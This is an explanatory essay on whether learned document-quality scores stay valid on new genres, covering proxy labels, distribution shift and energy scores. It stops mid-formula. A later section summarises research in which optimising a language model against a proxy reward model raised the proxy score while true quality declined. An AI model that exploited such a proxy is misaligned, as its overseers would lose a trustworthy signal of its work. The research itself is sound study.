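# Do learned document-quality scores stay valid on unfamiliar kinds of document?

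## What a dimension model is and what its scores claim

A dimension model is a trained model that gives a document a numerical score for one dimension, meaning a quality it can have more or less of, such as clarity, novelty or educational value. Researchers have no common name for these models and call them quality classifiers, raters, learned metrics or reward models, depending on what they are used for.

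The main attraction of dimension models is their low price. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) paid 13,858 dollars to have GPT-4, a large language model (a system that generates text), rate 35,700 documents, or about 39 cents each. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) used a small dimension model to score 322 million documents in about 2,300 hours of graphics-processor time. At 39 cents each, GPT-4 ratings for those documents would have cost about 125 million dollars, and even at a hundredth of that price they would have cost more than a million.

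Many dimension models filter the text used to train language models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a much-copied example, FineWeb-Edu, for which a model that scores educational value selected 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a web collection of 15 trillion. Single scores like this have dominated the selection of training text since, according to *propella-1* (2026), which proposes labelling 18 properties of each document instead. Garrod and colleagues also use their scores as a reward, the quantity that a language model learns to increase when it writes. In *CRACQ*, Soltani, Belo and Tavares (2025) used 500 synthetic grant proposals to train a model that scores five traits, then tested it on real applications. They say that domain scope remains a difficulty.

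People eventually apply such a model to new kinds of document. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends two English classifiers to a hundred languages by machine-translating a sample of pages into English, scoring the translations with the English classifiers, and training new classifiers on those scores. This assumes that the English classifiers score machine-translated pages sensibly. Whether a score stays valid on unfamiliar documents depends on how the model produces it and on what its users take it to mean.

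### From document to number

The parts are few. The document goes in as a string of tokens. A text encoder, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text, turns the string into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that similar texts tend to get similar vectors. A scoring head, often no more than a weighted sum, turns the vector into one number:

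$$s(x) = g\big(w^\top f(x) + b\big)$$

Here $x$ is the document, $f$ is the encoder, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant learned in training, and $g$ is an optional function that rescales the score to a convenient range. Some models instead return an energy, an unnormalised number that is low when the document fits what training favoured.

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniScore, a family of models that score short generated texts such as answers, translations, summaries and headlines. OmniScore rates each text on clarity, informativeness, plausibility and faithfulness. An encoder turns the whole input into one vector, and four heads each compute their own weighted sum $z$ from it. Each sum is then rescaled to $1 + 4\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ runs from 0 to 1, so every score lands between 1 and 5. Even a tax form or a page of gibberish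 therefore gets a clarity score that looks like any other.

GPT-4.1 supplied the ratings for OmniScore's 539,015 training items. On 8,617 further items with human ratings, the best version differed from each item's average human rating by 0.78 points on average and came within one point about three times in four. This is less impressive than it sounds because the human ratings average 4.3 overall, so guessing 4.3 every time is guaranteed to come within one point nearly three times in five.

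Two practical choices matter for unfamiliar documents. The first is whether to train the encoder. Alam and colleagues trained the whole model, whereas the FineWeb-Edu team froze the encoder and trained only the head, which can then use only the differences between documents that the encoder already represents. The second is how to handle long documents. Many of these encoders can process only about 512 tokens at a time, so Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, split longer documents into segments, scored each one and averaged the scores. A 12,000-token document becomes 24 segments, and the average cannot reflect a contradiction between the document's beginning and ending.

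### Three ways to train it

Training adjusts the weights until the scores reproduce a target label, which can be a rating, a choice or a category. The label is usually a proxy for the dimension, which is a separate problem.

The plainest method is regression on ratings. Each training document $x_i$ has a rating $y_i$, and training minimises the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(s(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

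To create FineWeb-Edu's filter, the language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a linear head was trained on 410,000 of those ratings. The filter kept every page whose predicted score rounded to 3 or higher. On the other 50,000 pages, it achieved an F1 of 82 percent, which combines the share of kept pages that qualified with the share of qualifying pages that were kept. The test treated Llama 3's own ratings as correct, so it measures agreement with Llama 3 and doesn't show whether a teacher would agree.

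In pairwise training, a judge sees two texts and chooses the one with more of the quality. Wettig and colleagues connect choices to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of choosing B over A is $\sigma(s_B - s_A)$. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means about 73 percent and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. If $p$ is the judge's observed preference for B, the loss for the pair is

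$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(s_B - s_A) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The model uses the pairs only in training, and afterwards it scores one document at a time. *SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant across 42 dimensions, with a loss that falls to zero once the better text outscores the other by a fixed margin.

Asking a model to compare documents in pairs may work better than asking it to rate them one at a time. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, then had GPT-3.5 judge the same ten by both methods. Its comparisons agreed with their ranking at a Kendall coefficient of 0.79 (1 is the identical order, 0 no relation), and its single ratings at 0.61. This is weak evidence, since the test covered only ten documents and one quality. Peng and colleagues prefer single ratings. They object that comparison looks for differences that even people can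 hardly see, when a user may only want to know whether a document is good enough. That is a reasonable objection. They also object that comparing $N$ documents takes $N(N-1)$ comparisons, while rating them takes $N$. This is a much weaker objection, because not every pair has to be compared. Wettig and colleagues used 250,000 pairs per quality, and Garrod and colleagues later cut the judge's work twentyfold by reading its probabilities for the two answers instead of asking repeatedly.

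The remaining method does without judgments of individual documents. Someone picks a reference set of good text, draws a sample of ordinary text, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. With $y = 1$ for the reference set, $y = 0$ for ordinary text and a score between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = -y\,\log s(x) - (1-y)\,\log\big(1 - s(x)\big)$$

*DataComp-LM* (2024) took its good examples from a collection of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and its ordinary ones at random from the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a classifier computes at its best when it trains on equal numbers of both:

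$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)}$$

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of a document's probability in the reference set to its probability in ordinary text. A document ten times as probable in the reference set scores 10/11, or 0.91, however rare it is in both. For an unfamiliar kind of document, both probabilities are tiny, and the classifier must in effect estimate their ratio. It may be picking up format. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier with the same ingredients and found that it gave some well-formed, informative texts no chance of belonging to the reference set. The suggested explanation is that the reference set consisted of questions and answers, so the classifier came to treat the layout of a news article as a mark of low quality.

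### Order, level and meaning

Consider an invented example. A team has a language model rate science news articles for clarity from 1 to 5 and trains a clarity model on the ratings by regression. It does well on further science news. A legal publisher then runs it over court judgments, to choose clear ones for a student casebook. (Alam and colleagues, for their part, caution against uncritical use of OmniScore in legal settings.)

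The publisher could use the scores to tell which of two judgments is clearer, or to tell how clear a single judgment is, such as a 4. Either way, it will probably assume that the scores measure clarity and not something that went along with clarity in science news. To check, it would need criterion ratings, which are careful human ratings of clarity that play no part in training, here supplied by experienced law teachers. Rank agreement is the extent to which the scores and the criterion ratings put documents in the same order. Calibration is agreement in level, so documents that score 4 should have an average criterion rating of 4. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of clarity for this use.

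The training method limits what a user can conclude from a score. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Pairwise scores therefore rank documents but don't give their level on any rater's scale. The classifier's score of 0.91 is the probability that a document came from the reference set, in an artificial mixture where half the documents do, and not an amount of quality. Only regression is trained to predict a level in the rater's own units, and none of these losses guarantees that a score measures the intended quality.

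Suppose that law teachers score three judgments 3, 4 and 5 for clarity, and the model scores them 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8. The model ranks the judgments correctly but scores them far too low. This doesn't affect a publisher who takes the highest-scoring tenth of the archive, but a publisher who requires a score of at least 3 would get no judgments at all. The model may well still be measuring clarity, but on a different scale. OmniScore's data show a similar gap. GPT-4.1 rated the training summaries 1.62 for informativeness on average, while human raters gave the test summaries 4.24. The two sets contained different summaries, and Alam and colleagues attribute the gap to how they built and rated the sets, but a model trained on the first set can hardly be expected to match the level of scores in the second. Their best model had its largest error on summaries.

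Scores can also have the right level without putting documents in the right order. For example, the cues that separated clear from unclear science news might hardly vary among judgments, so the model gives every judgment a 3. If the teachers' ratings run from 1 to 5 and average 3, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the publisher no reason to prefer one judgment to another.

The failure of meaning is harder to notice because the order and level of the scores may both be correct. If the model responds mainly to subheadings, and the judges in this court who write clearly are also the ones who use subheadings, the scores will match the teachers' ratings. But if a clerk then adds subheadings to an impenetrable judgment, its score could rise by a whole point even though students find it no easier to follow.

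*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7 percent of the pages passed a threshold they had failed before. Part of the rise may be deserved, because a better-organised page may teach better, and the same argument would be stronger for a clarity score. But showing this would require asking readers, because the score itself cannot establish it.

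### Covariate, label and concept shift

All of these claims might hold for science news and fail for judgments because of a distribution shift, a difference between the documents (or their labels) in training and those in use. Write $x$ for the text and $y$ for the label it deserves. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) both distinguish shifts by which of two factors changes while the other stays fixed.

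Under covariate shift, the mix of documents, $p(x)$, changes but the relation of label to text, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Court judgments, for example, are full of numbered paragraphs and statutory citations, which science news almost never contains. A passage would get the same clarity rating in either kind of document, but a model trained on science news has seen few passages like these and must extrapolate. Its scores can still be accurate. When Alam and colleagues tried OmniScore on an outside collection of explanations, the average error was 0.30, well below the 0.78 on their own test set, although ratings that vary little are also easier to predict.

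Label shift changes the share of good documents, $p(y)$, while good and bad documents each look the same as before. It can easily occur within the court's judgments, but it hardly describes the move from news to judgments, since a clear judgment does not look like a clear news article. For example, 60 percent of the judgments in a first batch might be clear but only 20 percent in a second, with clear and unclear ones written just as before. Wording that made a judgment 90 percent likely to be clear in the first batch would then make it only 60 percent likely to be clear in the second. The probabilities fall, but the ranking of the judgments stays the same.

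Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same text deserves a different label. For example, a court judgment might repeat the phrase "the second defendant" eleven times in one paragraph. A science editor would find this clumsy and tiresome, and the language model that rated the news articles would probably have marked it down. A lawyer would find it clear, because in a judgment a change of wording suggests a change of person. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* notes that this kind of shift can arise where the classes depend on a frame of reference, and clarity depends on the reader. The formal definition holds $p(x)$ fixed, but a real move from newspapers to courts would change $p(x)$ too, so the publisher should expect covariate and concept shift together. The publisher can detect the covariate shift from the texts alone, for example by counting citations, but can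 detect the concept shift only by having lawyers rate some judgments.

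## Training targets that stand in for the dimension

The clarity model in the running example learns from ratings that are several steps removed from the clarity the team has in mind. The team writes a rubric, a set of instructions for rating clarity on a scale. A rater applies the rubric to each training document, and the rating becomes the target label. A small model, often called the student, then learns to reproduce the labels. Errors at each step carry over into the next. The usual test of a student compares its scores with labels held out from training, so the test can detect only errors from the last step.

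### The chain behind an educational score

FineWeb-Edu's filter is a useful example because its makers published every step. Under its rubric, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint, a page earns up to five points, one at a time. It earns the first if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The second is for pages that are more relevant to education, even if they are superficial or badly organised. For the third, a page must be coherent and introduce key concepts from school curricula. The fourth requires a clear, consistent style and a level no higher than grade school, as in a textbook chapter with exercises. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material at the same school level, free of complex content.

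The rubric is already a proxy. It adds up topic, organisation, style and school level, so a clear introduction to contract law for undergraduates would probably not score above 3. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the team focused the rater on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers. "Educational value" here means something like usefulness for teaching children, which the name doesn't make clear.

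Trait names are also an unreliable guide to what was scored when people do the marking. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, counts 34 differently named traits in five public collections of marked essays. Some collections use the same trait name, such as "organisation", but each has its own rubric, and Gaudeau warns that the definitions may be radically different. Two models described as scoring organisation may therefore have learned different things.

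Llama 3 read each page, wrote a justification of up to 100 words and gave a total score based on the rubric. To compare this with human judgment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students from a language-processing course rate 100 web pages using the same rubric, with three students rating each page. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a slightly newer version of the original rater. If this gap held everywhere, a page that Llama rates 3, just enough to pass the filter, would get about 2.2 from the students.

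The gap is not an estimate for web pages in general, because the researchers picked pages whose classifier scores had changed most in their Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment and then balanced the sample across Llama's scores. Balancing alone can produce a gap. Llama's ratings average about 1.3 on the classifier's own test pages, but they average 2.5 in a sample with equal numbers of each score from 0 to 5. Such a sample contains far too many high ratings, some of which are high by luck. If Llama's and the students' ratings had the same average and spread over all web pages and correlated at 0.7, the students' ratings would still average about 0.36 points lower on the balanced sample, which is nearly half the reported gap. The rest may well be a real difference, with Llama rating higher than the students do, at least on pages like these. A difference in average ratings doesn't show whether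 the students would have ranked the pages differently.

Agreement figures for other raters need the same care. Alam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's ratings with human ones on a subset of their data and report an agreement index of 0.90, which they call strong. The index compares the variance among raters with the largest variance possible on the scale, so two raters who always differed by one point on a five-point scale would still score roughly 0.9.

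The last step is the student classifier. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, has a table comparing its rounded scores with Llama's ratings for 46,867 pages outside the training data. The table implies a correlation of about 0.77. Llama rated 4,339 of the pages 3 or higher, and the student missed 38 percent of those. Llama gave 125 pages a 5, and the student gave a 5 to only one of those and to two others. The team reports an F1 of 82 percent, which seems to be an average over the pages at or above the threshold of 3 and the pages below it. For the pages at or above it, which the filter is supposed to find, the table gives an F1 of 68 percent.

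Hugging Face attributes most of these misses to noise in Llama's ratings. It also warns that the classifier may favour academic-looking text and may do less well on specialised or higher-education material. Both warnings could apply to court judgments, which are specialised and look academic.

### Metrics, votes and costs as labels

Many labels come from sources other than a rater with a rubric. For example, a team may train a student model to imitate an automatic metric, which is a formula or model that scores texts. *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking* (Pernes, Mendes and Martins, 2022) does this to choose among machine-written summaries of news articles. In the version that human judges evaluated, the target was the sum of a consistency score and a relevance score. Consistency is the average confidence, over the words of a summary, that the article supports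 them. Relevance is consistency multiplied by a similar average for how much of a human-written reference summary the new summary covers. New articles have no reference summary, so a student that could predict the target without one would be useful.

Their student reads the article and a candidate summary and returns an energy. In training, it sees up to $k = 8$ candidates for each article, numbered from the highest metric score to the lowest, and minimises

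$$L = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{-E_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{-E_j}}$$

where $E_i$ is the energy of candidate $i$. The first factor is the probability, according to the student, that candidate 1 is the best of all. The second is the probability that candidate 2 is the best of those that remain, and so on down the list. With two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that lower is better.

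On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, choosing the candidate with the lowest energy according to the student raised average consistency from the summariser's usual 83.2 to 86.0, and relevance from 52.2 to 54.7. CLIFF, a competing system, scored 82.6 and 51.9. Both scores also rose when Pernes and colleagues applied the student to summaries from a different summariser.

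Two linguists compared summaries of 30 XSum articles by CLIFF and the re-ranker without knowing which system had written which. For factual consistency, they preferred CLIFF in 27 percent of comparisons and the re-ranker in 10 percent, and called the rest ties. For relevance, the figures were 28 and 8 percent. Yet the re-ranker's summary had the higher consistency score for 22 of the 30 articles. In three cases, both linguists found CLIFF's summary more consistent. The re-ranker's summary contained obvious inventions in all three, but still had the higher consistency score in two.

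This was a small test, and on a second collection, with longer summaries, the linguists preferred the re-ranker to CLIFF for relevance and fluency. But the XSum result shows that the fault lay in the training target, which the student reproduced even on another system's summaries. The re-ranker also improved fluency, although nobody had trained it to. On XSum, the linguists found the re-ranked summaries more fluent than the summariser's ordinary output in 30 percent of comparisons and less fluent in 7 percent, but hardly more consistent and no more relevant. Pernes and colleagues suspect that the model or its target metrics are biased towards fluent text.

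Records of people's behaviour, such as citations or upvotes, are another easily collected source of labels. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes an influential example. WebText, the training set for the early language model GPT-2, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes. GPT-3's developers then trained a classifier on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to filter web pages. The filter's judgments therefore depend partly on votes on Reddit posts. People vote for a post because the linked page is good, but also because they like the title or agree with the poster, and they can't vote for a post they never see. Citations have similar defects as a label for merit or novelty. A paper in a crowded field has more possible citers than an equally original paper in a small one, and a paper published last month has hardly any citations.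 A model trained to predict novelty from citation counts would therefore score papers partly by the size of their field.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined the classic case of a badly chosen label, a widely used commercial algorithm that helped American health systems find patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's future cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But unequal access to care meant that less money went to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker at any given score. In the very high-risk group, they had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra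 help from 17.7 to 46.5.

According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have suited an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers to change the training label from cost to a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

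The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' actual illnesses, which is a conventional test of validity. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 commentary, therefore seems too pessimistic when it argues that both the model and its use of cost as a measure would have passed such a test. The model would have passed a comparison of predicted costs with actual costs, which is the kind of test that most dimension models get.

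### Why held-out accuracy misses a poor label

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model's scores agree with the labels on documents outside the training data. Suppose that the clarity model's scores correlate with the language model's ratings at 0.9 on new science articles, and that those ratings correlate with real clarity at 0.6. The correlation between the scores and real clarity could then lie anywhere in a wide range centered on 0.54, the product of the two.

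To find the range, rescale the score $S$, the label $L$ and the dimension $D$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then split $S$ and $D$ into a part that follows the label and a remainder:

$$S = aL + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,U, \qquad D = bL + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,V$$

Here $a = 0.9$ is the correlation between score and label, and $b = 0.6$ is the correlation between label and dimension. The remainders $U$ and $V$ have mean 0 and variance 1 and don't correlate with $L$. If we multiply the two expressions and take the average, the cross terms vanish and leave

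$$\mathrm{corr}(S,D) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\mathrm{corr}(U,V)$$

The held-out test gives no information about $\mathrm{corr}(U,V)$, which can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1. The correlation between score and clarity therefore lies in the range

$$0.54 \pm \sqrt{0.19 \times 0.64} \approx 0.54 \pm 0.35$$

or from 0.19 to 0.89.

Two student models can match a language model's ratings equally well yet differ greatly in how well they measure clarity. For example, the ratings might respond partly to clarity, $D$, and partly to brevity, $B$, which is unrelated to clarity in these articles. In standard units, the rating might be $0.6D + 0.8B$. If one student learns the score $0.89D + 0.46B$ and another learns $0.19D + 0.98B$, each correlates with the ratings at 0.9, so no held-out test against those ratings, however large, could tell them apart. But the first student measures clarity much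 better than the ratings it learned from, while the second mostly measures brevity. Which score a student learns depends on what the encoder makes easy to learn, and length is much easier to learn than clarity.

A weaker student widens the range of possible correlations between score and dimension. The correlation is certain to be positive only if $a^2 + b^2$ is greater than 1. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier's 0.77 for $a$, and still assuming 0.6 for $b$, it could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.97. The true figure is probably well above the bottom of that range, but only ratings of the dimension itself could establish that.

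Held-out accuracy can even be higher for the worse of two models. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how this can happen when arrests are used as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because more policing means more arrests per offence. A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and users who read arrests as crime will wrongly conclude that the person is more likely to offend.

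In general, leaving out a feature improves prediction of the true outcome if the feature enters the prediction linearly and, after accounting for the other features, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on data released by the researchers who had studied the health algorithm. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients for enrolment.

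The released data are synthetic records that imitate the originals, so the exact size of the improvement may not carry over. A more important limit is that the problem comes from systematic error in the label, which raters' habits tend to produce. If the label differs from the truth only by random, independent noise, extra features generally help a model predict both. Suppose the language model in the running example gives high ratings to anything in the house style of a famous newspaper. A clarity model that recognises the style will match the ratings better on held-out articles but may well measure clarity less accurately.

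### How a label can work in one genre and fail in another

The correlation between label and dimension depends on the documents as well as on the rater. Suppose that the language model's rating equals clarity minus a penalty for length, and that length and clarity are unrelated. Science news articles are similar in length, so the penalty varies little. If its variance is a quarter of the variance of clarity, ratings and clarity correlate at $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. Court judgments can run from two pages to two hundred. If the variance of the penalty is four times that of clarity, the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the same rater and rubric. Even a careful human check of the ratings on science news would have missed this problem, because the ratings there are excellent.

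The health algorithm's label has the same weakness. Cost is probably a fair guide to need among patients with equal access to care, but it fails in comparisons between groups with unequal access, because differences in their spending partly reflect that inequality.

A rubric can also combine qualities that go together in one genre but conflict in another. Alam and colleagues define clear text as well-structured, fluent, concise and easy to understand, with little ambiguity and few grammatical problems. These qualities rarely conflict in a headline or a short summary, but they often do in a court judgment, where a judge who spells out every exception to a rule is less ambiguous but also less concise. The rubric has no guidance on how to weigh concision against ambiguity, so a law teacher and a language model could easily weigh them differently.

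In other cases the rubric excludes a genre more or less openly. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the educational filter strongly favours pages on education and history and reduces the share of pages on business, finance and law. Legal pages on the web may score low partly because they explain things badly, but the rubric also reserves its fourth and fifth points for grade-school material, so a legal page for adults would get few points however well it explained its subject. Even if the classifier predicted the rubric's scores accurately, it would be a poor tool for a law teacher looking for course readings.

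A student model trained on an automatic metric's scores inherits the limits of the metric's own training data. Pernes and colleagues note that the models behind their summary metrics were trained on news, which makes the metrics less reliable in other domains. A student could reproduce such a metric's scores perfectly on medical reports and still be no more accurate than the metric.

### What happens when users keep the highest scores

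Most users of dimension models keep only the highest-scoring documents. This makes errors worse, because the top of the list includes many documents whose scores are too high by chance, along with the good ones.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let true quality $q$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ is normal and independent of quality, with mean 0 and variance $v$. The average quality of the documents with score $s$ is then

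$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+v}$$

The top 1 percent of a normal distribution averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{1+v}$. This gives the following averages for the documents that a user keeps:

| Documents kept | Error variance | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 1 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
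| Top 1% | 3 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

Stricter selection widens the gap between score and quality from 1.24 to 1.88. When the error variance rises to 3, the selected documents score higher than before but are lower in quality.

The problem is worse in mixed collections, where a model that is noisier on an unfamiliar genre will fill the top of the ranking with that genre, even if it has no bias for or against it. Suppose that half of an archive is familiar and half is unfamiliar, that the two halves are equally good, and that the model's error variance is 1 on the familiar half and 3 on the unfamiliar half. If a user keeps the top-scoring 1 percent of the archive, about 92 percent of the selected documents will be unfamiliar. Their average quality will be 1.2, against 2.3 for the familiar ones.

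In this simple case, stricter selection still raises quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful when people optimise for it. In its more severe form, pushing the score higher makes quality fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this overoptimisation.

The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It concerns reward models, whose scores serve as the reward for a language model's answers. Measuring true quality at every stage would have taken endless human ratings, so a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. The experimenters trained proxy reward models to imitate it and then optimised a language model against a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later declined, although the optimisation was still aiming at a higher proxy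 score. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model adjusts itself by trial and error, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output has moved from where it started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it learned from. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By the time $d$ is about 2.7 times as large, the whole gain has gone. Larger language models did better overall but overoptimised by about the same amount. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting point raised the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score.

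*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The same curve fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic one. Length was part of the problem, and smaller models relied on it more. Yet correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known bias from a score is not enough.

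Both studies used a stronger model in place of people, so they measured the decline relative to a better proxy. The result is still informative because the experimenters knew exactly which target the weaker proxy was supposed to match. There is no rule yet for how much optimisation against a given set of ratings is possible before this decline begins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* observes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

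For a dimension model, the danger depends on who can respond to the scores. The legal publisher only chooses among existing judgments, so its situation is close to the simple case in the table. If clerks learn what raises the score and start to write for it, they will produce documents unlike any in the archive, and the score may no longer track clarity. Garrod and colleagues take this risk deliberately by using their educational scores to reward a language model for its writing, and the model can generate far more variations than any clerk could.

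### When the outcome justifies the proxy

A user may reply that a proxy needs no further defence if using it produces the outcome they want. This is a strong argument, and FineWeb-Edu illustrates it. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares language models of the same size trained on equal amounts of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team also chose the threshold of 3 by comparing benchmark results. If the purpose is to train models that do well on such tests, it hardly matters whether Llama's ratings capture educational value. The experiment measured that performance directly, which is better evidence than any correlation with a label.

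However, the argument applies only to the outcome the team measured. The threshold was a compromise, since other benchmarks didn't benefit in the same way, and models trained on the unfiltered collection were better at predicting text from Reddit, Twitter and the broad web. Even the impressive gain on ARC is partly to be expected, because the filter selects grade-school material and ARC tests grade-school science. The gain doesn't show whether the filter can find good readings on contract law for a law teacher.

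The benchmark results also apply only to the collection as a whole. They show that high-scoring text is, on average, better training material than a random sample of the web, but not that a particular page with a score of 4 is educational or better than a page with a score of 3.

The legal publisher could make the same argument for its casebook. If students who use it understand the cases better than students who use an ordinary one, the selection has worked, whatever the scores measure. But the publisher still couldn't use a score of 2 to tell a judge that her judgment is unclear, and it would have to run a new study before using the model to choose tax guidance for the public.

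## What an energy score measures

An energy of −3, where lower means better, looks like a measurement, but its meaning depends on what the model compared in training.

### Energies and probabilities

An energy function defines a probability for every possible document:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

The sum runs over all possible documents $x'$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three documents could exist, with energies 1, 2 and 4. The values of $e^{-E}$ are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, so $Z$ is 0.522 and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

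For real text, $Z$ has too many terms to add up. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) scored passages whose last 40 tokens could each be any of 50,096 tokens, which allows about $10^{188}$ different endings. Researchers can estimate $Z$ from a sample, but they usually avoid doing so. Dai and Du (2026) write in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the methods for training energy models differ mainly in how they avoid or approximate $Z$.

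Avoiding it is easy when the aim is to compare documents, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{E(B) - E(A)}$$

A document whose energy is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever $Z$ is. As with pairwise scores, adding 10 to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $Z$ changes to compensate. Two equally good models trained on such comparisons may therefore give the same document energies of −3 and 7.

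### Comparisons that training leaves open

A single unknown constant does little harm to someone who only wants a ranking. The situation is worse when a model learns to choose among several outputs for the same prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a candidate output. The probability of the candidate is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Each prompt has its own $Z(x)$, which cancels whenever the model compares two candidates for that prompt. Training therefore leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

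Suppose a model learns to choose between summaries of the same court judgment, much as the re-ranker of Pernes and colleagues chose between summaries of the same news article. It gives two summaries of one judgment energies of 2 and 3, and two summaries of another energies of 5 and 7. Adding 10 to the first pair makes them 12 and 13. The model still makes the same choice within each pair, by the same margin, so its training loss is unchanged. But the first judgment's summaries now have the highest energies of the four instead of the lowest. If the publisher kept every summary in its archive with an energy below 4, its selection would depend on constants that training never determined.

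The same problem can affect a model that scores whole documents. Training determines the difference between two documents' energies only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If the clarity team trains on pairs of science articles and later adds pairs of court judgments, but never pairs a judgment with an article, it could add any constant to the energies of all the judgments without changing the loss. A user can still sort both kinds of document by energy into a single list, but the relative position of the two genres will come from the network's architecture, its starting weights, and whatever features the genres share. If the model has learned the differences within each genre correctly, a modest number of mixed pairs would be enough to determine the constant, provided that raters can sensibly compare a judgment with an article.

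The choice of loss matters here. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, trained energy models to distinguish human text from machine text in two ways. One was a ranking loss,

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + E(x^+) - E(x^-)\big)$$

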